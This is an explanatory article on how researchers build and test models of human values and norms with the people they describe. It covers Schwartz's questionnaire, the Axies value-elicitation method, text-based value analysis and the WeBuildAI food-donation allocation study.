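# Building and testing models of human values and norms with the people they describe

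## What is a model of values or norms, and when is it human-grounded?

A value model is a computational representation of what a person or group values, which software can use to predict or explain their judgements. A norm model represents which behaviour a group approves of, in which situations and how strongly. Psychologists, computer scientists and designers build such models to compare populations in a survey, rank the posts in a feed, steer a chatbot, or let an assistant answer someone's mail as that person would. Some builders take a model's content from theory or experts. A model is human-grounded when its builders instead take the content from lay people, usually the people it describes, and let them judge whether the result is right.

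### Values, norms and preferences

*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical digital assistant that handles a lecturer's correspondence while she is away. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The lecturer values consistency and has declined such requests before, so the assistant sends a polite refusal in her name. She would have granted this one, because in an emergency this serious, care for the student outweighs consistency.

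Her earlier refusals are preferences, meaning choices of one option over another on particular occasions. Consistency and care are values, which she treats as important in many situations unrelated to deadlines. A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a given kind of situation. There would be one here if her whole department expected lecturers to grant extensions after a family emergency. She could privately think it too soft and still know that colleagues would blame her for breaking it. The assistant had a record of her preferences and still got her wrong. That record fits a person who ranks consistency above everything just as well as it fits one who puts care first once the emergency is bad enough.

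*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in defining values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles". *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) compares ten definitions and finds that theorists disagree about what kind of thing a value is (a belief, a conception, a principle, a conviction) but largely agree on two points that matter more for building a model: values guide action, and groups as well as individuals can hold them.

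Preferences are still useful evidence of what people value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a choice carries information about all three but is not the same as any of them. Much of the technical literature does not make this distinction. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gathered 576 papers that cite at least one of four much-cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback. They kept the 94 that treat value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, as a central concern, and two annotators answered a list of questions about each. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in their place, and 91% did not identify a particular group of people whose values should count. The choice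 of sample makes this result more likely, because three of the four starting papers have human preferences or human feedback in their titles and the papers that cite them probably share their methods. The 82% figure therefore describes the large body of research on training AI with human feedback, not every attempt to put values into software.

The figures also rest on the annotators' judgement, and the annotators did not always agree. On the question whether a paper defines value, pairs of them gave the same answer 75.1% of the time, which sounds comfortable. But suppose that two people each answer "no" for 80% of the papers without reading any. They will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of chance-corrected agreement, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

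κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.751 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The 0.22 in this illustration happens to match the average that Smart and colleagues report for the question. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all answers fall on one side, as they do here, so the low value does not show that anyone read carelessly. It does suggest treating the 79% only as "a large majority" rather than as an exact figure. The result on preferences is firmer, with 85.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.47.

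### Four forms of model

The lecturer's outlook could go into software in several ways, and the choice of form decides what the software can do with it. (All numbers for her are invented.)

The simplest model is a weighted list of values, such as care 0.6 and consistency 0.4. It is compact and makes people easy to compare. But it can't be used to decide how to answer the student's email, because it doesn't link the severity of an emergency to either value.

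A scoring function supplies the connection by multiplying each feature of a case by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose the score is 3 × severity − 2 × precedent, where severity runs from 0 to 1 and precedent is 1 when granting the request would break with earlier decisions. If granting an extension would break with earlier decisions, a mild emergency with severity 0.4 scores −0.8 and the assistant refuses, while a grave one with severity 0.9 scores +0.7 and the assistant grants the extension. In machine learning, a reward model is a function that scores behaviour by how well it fits what people want. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) describes a system that builds a reward model for a single person and helps them clarify their idea of the value in the process. The weakness of a scoring function is that it can use only the features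 someone thought to include, so if severity is left out, no choice of weights will recover it.

Norms can naturally be written as conditional rules, each of which pairs a situation with a behaviour and a degree of approval. For example, a rule might assign strong approval to extending a deadline after a death in the family. Software can check such a rule if its condition is concrete enough. In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno give the example of a mutual-aid community where fairness came to mean that members do not ask for more help than they volunteer. In *Towards a computational model of social norms*, Bölöni, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) instead gave a numerical score to each quality that a culture prizes, such as dignity or politeness. They treated a norm as the demand to keep these scores high in one's own eyes and in those of peers and the public. They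 tested whether the model could explain why people behave as they do in a flower-selling scam on the Spanish Steps in Rome. The researchers wrote the model and judged the explanation themselves, so the work is clearly not human-grounded.

The remaining form is structured text or a graph, which keeps the reasons visible. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) defines a value taxonomy as a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links with no loops, with general concepts at the top and checkable conditions at the bottom. Each node can carry a number for its importance, and a parent's importance is the average of its children's. In the paper's example, again from mutual aid, a community of single mothers worried about members who asked for help but never offered it, and understood fairness as balanced give and take. A later community that supported older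 people rejected this reading because older members mostly need help and seldom volunteer. They understood fairness as an even division of work among the helpers. The graph places both readings under "fairness". If a group rates the first at 0.2 and the second at 0.8, fairness gets 0.5, and members can trace that number to the two readings and argue about it.

Free text without such structure is harder to use. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that efforts to collect values from the public often end in agreement on vague comments, such as "The AI should be fun." A builder cannot tell whether that comment expresses a value, a rule or a passing preference.

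### The Schwartz values and the PVQ-RR

Among weighted lists, the one that Schwartz developed is especially common. Its refined version has 19 values, which *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* arranges in four broader groups:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence (caring), benevolence (dependability), universalism (concern), universalism (nature), universalism (tolerance) |
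| Self-enhancement | achievement, power (dominance), power (resources), face |
| Conservation | personal security, societal security, conformity to rules, interpersonal conformity, tradition, humility |

Researchers measure these values with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ-RR. Respondents read 57 short statements, three for each value, about a fictitious person of their own gender. They mark how similar they are to that person, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reproduces one of the statements, "It is important to her to care for nature".

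Scoring takes two steps. The researcher first averages the person's ratings of the three nature statements, so ratings of 5, 6 and 5 give a raw score of 5.33. The researcher then centres the score by subtracting the person's mean rating over all 57 items, which corrects for people who tend to give high or low ratings. If that mean is 4.2, the centred score is 5.33 − 4.2 = +1.13, and nature ranks well above this person's average value. Someone with the same three ratings but a mean of 5.5 gets −0.17.

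Since every value has the same number of items, a person's 19 centred scores add up to zero, and the profile can show only their priorities. A person who cares intensely about everything and a person who cares mildly about everything may end up with identical profiles. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* calls centring conventional but notes that some researchers criticise it, and so reports a second round of tests on uncentred scores. The scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), recommends centring for some types of analysis and not for others. The direction of the scale can also cause errors. In a related ten-value questionnaire documented by GESIS, a German social-science institute, 1 means "very much like me", so comparing scores without adjusting for direction would reverse a person's priorities.

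Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the PVQ-RR on 53,472 people in 32 language versions. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most. A value is measured reliably when the three answers for it rise and fall together. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reports reliability coefficients from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for universalism (nature), where 1 would be perfect. If a model predicts someone's humility score incorrectly, the score's low reliability may therefore be the reason.

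The PVQ-RR is only half human-grounded, because respondents weight the values on a list that a psychologist supplied. Some projects instead ask the people concerned for context-specific values, which apply to one setting such as energy policy.

### Where the term comes from, and why experts are a doubtful stand-in

The term "human-grounded" is borrowed from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They wanted better evidence for claims that a machine-learning model is interpretable, meaning that someone can explain it in terms a human understands, and they divided the possible tests by who takes part and in what task. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with the system's help. In human-grounded evaluation, human subjects, who can be lay people, do a simplified task, which is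 cheaper and allows larger samples. In functionally grounded evaluation, the researcher measures a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as a small number of features, without involving human subjects.

In research on values, the term "human-grounded" is broader, because lay people provide the model's content as well as judging it. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, lay people are often a convenient substitute for busy specialists. But when a model describes what the lecturer values, she is the specialist, and an ethicist or engineer would be standing in for her.

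AI practitioners are an imperfect substitute for the public because they prioritize somewhat different values. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) put the same questions to 743 people who matched the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) and 175 AI practitioners. After they removed inattentive respondents, 516, 607 and 140 remained. Each person picked the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. In the census-matched group, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than this group did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. Political leaning accounts for about 27% of the difference over fairness, as 52% of the practitioners called themselves liberal-leaning,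 compared with 26% of the public. Crowdworkers' choices were close to the general public's.

The groups did agree that privacy should come before performance when the two conflict. The practitioners may not be a representative sample, since 156 of the 175 answered an open call on Twitter. The 12 values came from published AI ethics guidelines, and the researchers reworded some of them. For example, they replaced "non-maleficence" with "safety" because pilot participants had not understood it. Lay people could rank the values differently from the experts but could not add new ones. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust the weights practitioners give these values, but it does not show how far the public would have changed the list.

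### Four tests of a model

People might want at least four things from a model of values or norms, and a model that succeeds at one may fail at another.

A model of values or norms is usually expected to predict held-out judgements, the answers that its builders set aside while fitting it. For yes-or-no judgements, one can count the correct predictions or compute kappa between model and person. For a profile of values, the natural measure is rank correlation, which measures how closely two lists agree in order. It runs from +1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse. For n items without ties, Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If a person ranks care, security, achievement and tradition in that order, and the model swaps only the first two, the squared differences sum to 2 and the correlation is 1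 − 12/60 = 0.8. Rank correlation ignores how far apart the items are. It can also be high for a model that doesn't distinguish between people. Where most people rank values in much the same order, a program that returns the average order for everyone will score well.

To test whether people understand a model, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose forward simulation, in which people see an explanation and a new input and predict the model's output. The lecturer, for example, would see the scoring function above and a new request, and predict whether the assistant will refuse. She could predict correctly every time and still think the function misrepresents her values, so this test doesn't measure whether she agrees with it.

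Self-recognition is whether a person judges that a model of her values describes her correctly. Researchers can test it by showing people a model of their values, even one that software inferred from their chats, and asking whether it describes them. Hegemann and colleagues built a 13-item questionnaire for a related impression, perceived value alignment. In ratings from 607 people, they found that this impression has two parts, whether a system seems to understand what matters to the user and whether its actions reflect it. They found the same two parts in ratings from another 259 people. Such ratings measure perception, and people might recognise themselves in a vague or flattering profile that barely describes them, so researchers also need to test the model's predictions.

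Measuring benefit is closest to what Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation, because it requires real people with something at stake and a comparison with what they would have done otherwise. For the lecturer, the comparison might be with a plain out-of-office reply or with a colleague who answers her mail. An assistant could predict her decisions, explain its reasons clearly and seem to her to represent her fairly, but still save her no time if she has to reread every message before it goes out.

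## Where does the list of values come from if experts do not write it?

People can rank only the values they are given. One way to get a list without asking an expert is to collect what people write about a decision that affects them, then identify the values behind their reasons. *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) presents a procedure for a small group of annotators to do this, with software that selects what they read. The resulting values are specific to a context, and so are their definitions. On social media, for example, privacy can mean control over who collects and spreads information about you.

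The case for such lists is practical. A municipality planning its energy supply could ask residents to choose between two Schwartz values, security and self-direction, or between landscape preservation and energy independence. Liscio and colleagues expected residents to find the second choice easier and the municipality to learn more from it.

### From opinions to a list

Axies needs a large collection of opinions on one topic. Liscio and colleagues used opinions from two public consultations run with Participatory Value Evaluation, a method that asks citizens to act as advisers to their government. Participants see policy options and their effects, choose which options they would recommend within the government's limits, and can explain their choices in writing. One consultation, in April and May 2020, asked people in the Netherlands how to relax the Covid-19 restrictions. The other asked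 residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality, about its move to renewable energy.

One participant wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again because "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona." The reason for this preference suggests a value, which an annotator might call "mental health". The researchers machine-translated the comments into English because not all the annotators were fluent in Dutch. They also removed empty comments, which left 59,461 opinions on Covid-19 and 3,221 on energy.

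This is far too much for anyone to read, so the software has to choose. It uses a sentence-embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (here a list of 768 numbers) so that texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. Values get vectors too. An annotator describes a value *v* by a name *n* and a set of keywords *K*, and the software computes

M(v) = (M(n) + Σ M(k)) / ‖M(n) + Σ M(k)‖, with the sum running over every keyword k in K.

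In words, it adds the vector of the name to the vectors of the keywords and rescales the result to length 1.

The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For each unread opinion, the software tracks the distance to the nearest opinion that someone in the group has seen or value that this annotator has named, whichever is closer. It then shows her the opinion with the largest distance, a rule known as farthest-first traversal.

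Four invented opinions illustrate the rule. Suppose their vectors have only two numbers, so each can be drawn as an arrow on paper. A ("Grandparents are lonely") points at 0°, B ("People who live alone need visitors") at 20°, C ("Small shops are going under") at 60° and D ("The country can't afford this") at 90°. Say the random first pick is A. D is farthest from A, so the annotator reads it next. If D gives her no ideas, she reads C next. But suppose D prompts her to name the value "economic prosperity", with "bankruptcy" as its only keyword. If the name points at 80° and the keyword at 60°, with arrows of equal length, the value points at 70°. That is only 10° from C, so the software treats C as mostly covered and shows her B instead.

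| Unread opinion | Distance after A | After A and D | After A, D and the new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (20°) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| C (60°) | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| D (90°) | 1.00 | read | read |

With this rule, annotators see unusual concerns early, which is useful for a list that should leave nothing out. For the same reason, a policy maker can't use the list to tell how many citizens hold each value. Garbled translations are probably also far from everything else, so the annotators may see a disproportionate number of them. Liscio and colleagues did not compare the rule with a random reading order, so nobody knows how much it helped.

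After each opinion, the annotator adds a value, edits an existing one or moves on. When she names a new value, the software suggests five similar words as keywords. To refine a value, she can also call up opinions close to it. She decides when to stop, but is advised to continue until several new opinions in a row have not changed her list. A chart of her recent actions helps her see when this happens. In the study, the process took a little over an hour per topic.

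Three annotators then merge their lists. Three lists of 11 values would make 528 pairs, so the software presents the two most similar values first. Merging those shortens the list and removes many later comparisons. The annotators who named the two values explain what they meant, and the group merges the values, rewords them or leaves both alone. If the group leaves a pair alone, the software does not show it again. When the group is satisfied, it writes a defining goal for each value. For economic prosperity, for example, the goal is being able to pay for what you need.

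Two groups of three annotators merged their individual lists of values for Covid-19 and for energy, and each merger took just under two hours. Before merging, the individual lists held about 67 values in total for Covid-19 and about 77 for energy.

| Topic and group | Final list, in alphabetical order |
|---|---|
| Covid-19, group 1 | autonomy, being social, care, control, economic prosperity, enjoyment, fairness, feasibility, nuclear family, safety, well-being |
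| Covid-19, group 2 | acceptance of misbehavior, autonomy, belonging to a group, conformity, economic security, equality, mental health, pleasure, safety and health |
| Energy, group 1 | community, distributional justice, distrust, effectiveness, energy independence, equal opportunities, guidance, innovation, landscape preservation, planning for rainy days, regional benefits, representation, support, sustainability |
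| Energy, group 2 | community, fairness, free market economy, freedom, inevitability, initiative, involvement, local benefit, nature and landscape, organizational leadership, support, technical reliability, technological innovation |

Most of these are recognisably things people care about. "Inevitability" and "distrust" look more like beliefs about energy policy than values, and a citizen could hold either belief without treating it as important in its own right.

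### How the lists compare with Schwartz's

The 2021 study tested only the Axies lists. A longer 2022 study by Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, added the older, ten-value version of the Schwartz list for comparison.

Two graduate students with a background in technology and policy served as policy experts. They rated, from 1 to 5, how much knowing citizens' preferences about each value would help a policy maker on each topic. They saw the values from all five lists in random order, without being told which list each value came from. Separately, 72 crowdworkers each received one list. They rated how clear the values were and how easily they could tell pairs of values apart, then used the list to label some of 100 randomly chosen opinions on the topic. These 72 passed the attention checks, out of 115 who finished the task.

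The table gives the results as Cliff's delta (δ). If one score is drawn at random from each list, δ is the probability that the Axies score is higher minus the probability that it is lower. Without ties, a δ of 0.66 would mean that the Axies score is higher 83% of the time. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the lists did not really differ.

| Test | Covid-19 lists against Schwartz | Energy lists against Schwartz |
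|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to a policy maker | Axies higher (δ = 0.66, p = 0.04) | Axies higher (δ = 0.92, p = 0.001) |
| Clarity | no significant difference (δ = −0.37, p = 0.13) | Schwartz clearer (δ = −0.74, p = 0.001) |
| Telling two values apart | no significant difference (δ = −0.06, p = 0.57) | no significant difference (δ = −0.21, p = 0.08) |
| Labels per opinion | more with Axies (δ = 0.43, p < 0.001) | more with Axies (δ = 0.36, p < 0.001) |
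| Agreement between labellers | higher with Axies (δ = 0.43, p = 0.02) | higher with Axies (δ = 0.39, p = 0.03) |

The first row is the least surprising, because a list that people wrote while reading about energy will contain items about energy, and a name such as "energy independence" shows any rater which topic it came from. The result confirms that the method does what its designers intended. It is weaker evidence about individual values, because the same two experts had rated the Axies values for the 2021 study and partly changed their minds. In 2021 they rated care (Covid-19) and representation (energy) below the midpoint for their own topics. The second time, the low-rated values were representation, technological innovation, equal opportunities and control. They rated control, a Covid-19 value, above the midpoint for energy policy but below it for Covid-19.

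Context-specific lists also work poorly outside the context they were made for. For Covid-19 policy, the experts tended to find the Schwartz values more useful than the energy values (δ = 0.47), though this could be chance (p = 0.09). Someone who wants to compare populations or follow the same people across topics still has good reason to use a general list.

The general list was at least as easy to understand. The Axies values were clear enough, with mean ratings in the 2021 study of 4.41 out of 5 for Covid-19 and 4.11 for energy. Only "distrust" had a mean below 3, perhaps because its defining goal is that governments and large companies should not solve citizens' problems for them, which is hard to guess from the name. Schwartz's wording has had decades of refinement, and it was rated much clearer than the energy lists. All the lists contained some values that people found hard to tell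 apart. The share of pairs with a mean rating below 3 for distinctness was 11.1% for Schwartz, 14.3% for Covid-19 and 22.5% for energy. Schwartz's theory predicts some of this, since it treats neighbouring values as related. The neighbouring values conformity and tradition scored 1.67, while the opposing values conformity and self-direction scored 5.

The best evidence for context-specific values comes from the labelling, where workers with an Axies list found more values in each opinion, and agreed more often about which ones, than workers with the Schwartz list. List length can't explain this for Covid-19, where the Axies lists had 11 and 9 values and the Schwartz list had 10. Agreement was low for every list when measured with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two raters. It was poor on average for the Schwartz values, and only two of them reached the level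 conventionally called fair. Many Axies values reached that level, and a few did much better.

Two features of the design favour Axies. The 100 opinions came from the same consultation as the opinions behind the list, so the test doesn't show how well the list would fit opinions from another source, such as a newspaper's letters page on the same subject. The workers who used the Schwartz list were a separate group of 20 that the researchers added for the second study, so part of the gap could come from differences between the groups of workers.

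The labels for the energy opinions also show that the general Schwartz list combined concerns that the annotators had kept apart, since self-direction and universalism each overlapped with several Axies values. Stimulation and tradition overlapped with almost none. For Covid-19, the same was true of achievement and conformity, even though the second group had put a value called conformity on its own list. Workers evidently applied the two versions of "conformity" to different opinions, which suggests that a value's keywords and defining goal matter as much as its name.

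Liscio and colleagues also asked whether the two groups had found the same values. They compared a value from one group with a value from the other by Jaccard similarity, the number of opinions that received both labels divided by the number that received at least one. An opinion received a label if at least two of three workers chose it. Every value overlapped with at least one value on the other group's list. Some matches were obvious, such as economic prosperity and economic security, while the second group's "fairness" in energy policy was split between the first group's "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits".

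But this standard is easy to meet. If workers gave one label to 10 opinions and another to 12, a single shared opinion would give the labels a similarity of 1/21, or about 0.05, which would count as a match. The researchers call this part of the analysis qualitative and want a better experiment. The groups were also much alike, since all six annotators were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers working on values. Their agreement doesn't show that people from other backgrounds would have found the same values in the same comments.

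### Values in people's own writing

An older approach is to ask people what they value and let them answer at length. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues tried this in *Values in Words* (2015), and Wilson describes the work in detail in *Natural Language Processing for Personal Values and Human Activities* (2019). Participants in an online survey wrote one essay about the values that guide their lives and another about what they had done in the past week. They also filled in the Schwartz Value Survey, an earlier questionnaire that measures ten values.

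The researchers then looked for groups of words that tend to occur in the same essays. They discarded rare words and function words such as "the", noted which of the remaining words each essay contained, and used principal components analysis, a statistical technique that finds variables which rise and fall together. "God", "faith", "Bible" and "church" formed one theme, and "respect", "kind" and "compassion" belonged to another. They kept 16 themes from the essays on values and 27 from the essays on behaviour. A person's score on a theme is the share of their words that belong to it, so four words from a theme in a 100-word essay give a score of 4%.

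The value themes were related to 14 of the 27 behaviour themes, and the questionnaire to only 6. Wilson concludes that people's own words reveal values the questionnaire misses, and that these values are more closely tied to everyday behaviour.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks. A link counted if one score explained at least 1% of the variation in the other, a correlation of only 0.1. The 16 value themes had more chances to reach that threshold than the ten questionnaire scores. Most importantly, the value themes and the scores they were linked to both came from essays by the same person, and someone who likes to write about family will probably do so in both. Two of the questionnaire's six links were with relaxation and meetings, which had no link to any theme in the essays on values.

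The team repeated the analysis on status updates from 130,828 Facebook users, 1,260 of whom had completed the questionnaire. After they removed words that appeared in both a value theme and a behaviour theme, the text-based values again had far more links to behaviour than the questionnaire values did. Removing shared words deals with the most obvious form of the problem, but a devout user could still write "faith" in one post and "worship" in the next. That would link a value to a behaviour although both scores come from the same habit of posting about religion. Free text does seem to pick up concerns that the questionnaire leaves out, but showing that it predicts behaviour better would require observing the behaviour separately from the posts.

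Wilson later involved lay people in organising the values as well as supplying them. He collected value words by text message from people in Kenya, the Philippines and Trinidad and Tobago, and through online surveys in the United States and India. He added 50 terms from a list by Sir John Templeton and removed duplicates, which left 376 words and phrases. Software arranged these in a tree by similarity of meaning, and crowdworkers corrected it branch by branch, dragging words into the groups that made most sense to them. At least five workers sorted each branch, and Wilson used the most popular arrangement.

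On average, only 53% of the workers chose the winning arrangement. One tie was over how to group the words daughter, girlfriend, wife, husband, partner and spouse. Half of the leading votes separated them roughly by gender, and the other half separated daughter from the romantic partners. Both groupings are sensible, so a coin toss decided that small part of the tree. Wilson also replaced many of the workers' labels and moved some branches by hand, because workers who saw one branch at a time could not judge the whole tree.

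He tested the finished categories with word intrusion. Judges saw five words from one category and one from another, and picked the two that seemed not to belong. Their picks included the intruder 81% of the time, compared with a third of the time by guessing. The rate was 100% for art but only 36% for respect. In a second test, judges saw two posts from the online forum Reddit, one of which scored high on a category by word count, and chose the post that expressed the category better. They chose the high-scoring post 66% of the time when the other scored low and 72% when the other was average, compared with 50% by guessing. For society, they chose it over the low-scoring post only 7% of the time.

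Word intrusion tests whether the words in a category belong together, but not whether the category is a value. For example, the category "animals" had one of the best scores, 96%.

### Who checks the list?

People named their own values in Wilson's work, but for the Axies lists, researchers inferred values from what citizens wrote about nursing homes and wind turbines. Another comment from the Covid-19 consultation reads, "Someone's got to keep the economy going." An annotator could file it under economic prosperity, but nobody asked the writer, who alone could say whether they were thinking of the national economy, their own wages, or a duty that falls on those who are able to work.

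The annotators were also an unusual group, as all were highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35 years old. Some depended on the machine translation. Axies also uses expert theory, since it has annotators check their final list against five of the features that Schwartz considers essential to values. The 72 crowdworkers gave a lay judgement only of whether the values were clear and usable, and most of them were Europeans with no known connection to the consultations. Axies therefore meets only the first half of the requirement for a human-grounded method, because it takes its evidence from the people it describes but relies on others to interpret that evidence and judge the result.

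The organisers of a consultation could run the missing test simply by showing participants the finished list, asking each of them which value lay behind their own comment, and letting them answer "none of these". Agreement between participants and annotators would show how good the annotators' inferences were, and the number of "none of these" answers would show how much the list leaves out. The longer study did not include this step, and the participants it added were more crowdworkers.

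A language model that proposes the list would not close this gap by itself. It could read all 59,461 comments instead of a small selection, and read them in Dutch, which would remove two weaknesses of the original study. But like the six annotators, it would still infer other people's values from a sentence or two, and the people who wrote the comments would need to check its list too.

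## How do choices between cases become a model of someone's moral judgement?

A charity needs more than a list of values to decide which of two food pantries should get a van-load of bread. Few people could say how many extra miles a volunteer should drive to reach a poorer neighbourhood, but most can choose between two pantries. In pairwise elicitation, a person therefore chooses between two cases at a time, each described by the same few features. After a few dozen choices, software estimates how much weight the person gave each feature. The result is a scoring function like the one for the lecturer's assistant, but its weights come from the person's own choices.

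### From choices to weights

The standard model for such choices is logistic. It gives the probability that a person picks case A over case B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (x_A − x_B)))

Here x_A and x_B are the features of the two cases, and w holds one weight for each feature. The dot stands for a weighted sum like the one in the lecturer's scoring function, but taken over the differences between the two cases' features. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. As the total moves away from 0, the probability approaches 1 in one direction and 0 in the other.

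Suppose a volunteer's weights are −0.2 per mile of driving and 0.08 per percentage point of poverty in the neighbourhood (invented numbers). Pantry A is 10 miles farther away than pantry B, and the poverty rate around A is 30 points higher. The score is −0.2 × 10 + 0.08 × 30 = 0.4, so the model gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)) ≈ 0.60.

The software estimates the weights from the volunteer's choices. Suppose she picks A. The weights above gave that choice a probability of 0.60. With a weight of −0.3 per mile, the score would have been −0.6 and the probability only 0.35, so her choice is mild evidence for the smaller penalty per mile. The software multiplies the probabilities of all her choices and adjusts the weights until the product is as large as possible.

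The ratio of the weights is an exchange rate. Since 0.2 / 0.08 = 2.5, this volunteer would accept one more mile for every 2.5 points of poverty. The overall size of the weights reflects how predictable she is. If both doubled, the exchange rate would stay the same, but the probability of A would rise to 0.69. Someone who chooses erratically gets small weights. The model treats erratic choices as noise, although they could also come from a change of mind.

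### A food charity where the models vote

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and caterers, and volunteers drive it to shelters, food pantries and similar organisations. On a busy day, each of its dispatchers had more than 100 donations to assign, and they often made the convenient choice. A fifth of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would spread the food more evenly, but its staff were unsure how far volunteers should drive for the sake of equity. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) put that question to the people involved over a year.

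The researchers built 23 models: three for the charity's staff, eight for employees of recipient organisations, six for volunteers (including one for a couple who took part together) and six for donors. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a question about education had a degree. The people who eat the food did not take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the food arrived. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf, so the models are human-grounded only for those who run the service.

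In the first session, each participant thought aloud while choosing between recipients in 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs. The descriptions included factors such as travel time, poverty rate, income, organisation size and time since the last donation. Lee and colleagues fitted a weight for each factor, using a normal curve instead of the logistic one, which makes little practical difference. They also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the weighted sum predicted best.

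Fifteen participants later each wrote a second model themselves. They gave points to different levels of each factor and tried the model on a few pairs. Writing the rules changed some of their views. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, but decided while writing that size should not matter. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models.

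To compare the two models, participants first made choices for 50 new pairs. A researcher then showed them both models as graphs, labelled X and Y, and went through every pair where the models' predictions differed from each other or from the participant's choice. Participants chose the model that better represented their thinking before they found out which was which. The means below are calculated from individual accuracies, which are available for 14 of the 15 participants.

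| | Learned from choices | Written as rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on the new pairs | 83% | 78% |
| Range | 56% to 94% | 68% to 92% |
| More accurate for (one tie) | 10 people | 3 people |
| Chosen as more representative by | 10 people | 5 people |

Guessing would score 50%. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, had reported that the food-rescue models were roughly 90% accurate, but only the better ones turned out to be that accurate. The comparison also slightly favours the learned models, because they were both trained and tested on pairwise choices, and because many participants had updated the learned model last.

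The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rules over the learned model, although the rules matched only 76% of his answers and the model matched 90%. He thought that policy should follow from principles, and he did not trust his case-by-case answers. The rules of one member of the charity's staff favoured poor areas, while her learned model put more weight on travel time. She liked using the rules to push herself beyond day-to-day concerns, but chose the learned model because it captured what mattered in practice.

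Accuracy can't settle who was right, because if a person's choices conflict with a principle she endorses on reflection, a model that predicts those choices perfectly has learned the habit she wants to correct. The other four people who chose their rules similarly complained that their learned models had picked up patterns they rejected, such as a steadily growing preference for larger organisations. And the model a person chooses as the better of two may still not be good.

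All 23 models then vote on each donation. Every model ranks the available recipients, and the Borda rule turns ranks into points. With three recipients, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. Participants also decided how much each group should count. Nearly all of them gave the staff the most influence, and their average answer was 46 votes out of 100 for staff, 24 for recipient organisations, 19 for volunteers and 11 for donors. Here is an invented donation, for which everyone within a group agrees:

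| Group | Votes | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | shelter | pantry | youth club |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | pantry | youth club | shelter |
| Volunteers | 19 | pantry | shelter | youth club |
| Donors | 11 | youth club | pantry | shelter |

The shelter gets the most first-place votes, 46 to the pantry's 43, but the pantry wins by 143 points to 111 because no group ranks it last. The weights still matter a great deal, since three staff members share 46 votes while eight recipient organisations share 24. One staff member's model therefore counts about five times as much as one recipient organisation's.

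Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all. The coefficient was 68 under the human dispatchers, 42 under the algorithm and 32 under random allocation. With the algorithm, the median poverty rate of the areas receiving donations rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The simulation included only some of the constraints that dispatchers face, such as opening hours, so real deliveries might not have been as short.

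In interviews, all participants said involving several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. One volunteer had doubted that an algorithm could help with such complex decisions, but said he trusted it "wholeheartedly" after seeing how his models performed. Staff members discovered that they disagreed about the size of organisations, and that volunteers cared less about travel time than they had assumed. But another volunteer came to trust the charity less, because its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, which mattered most to her. She also couldn't tell whether the others had put as much thought into their models as she had.

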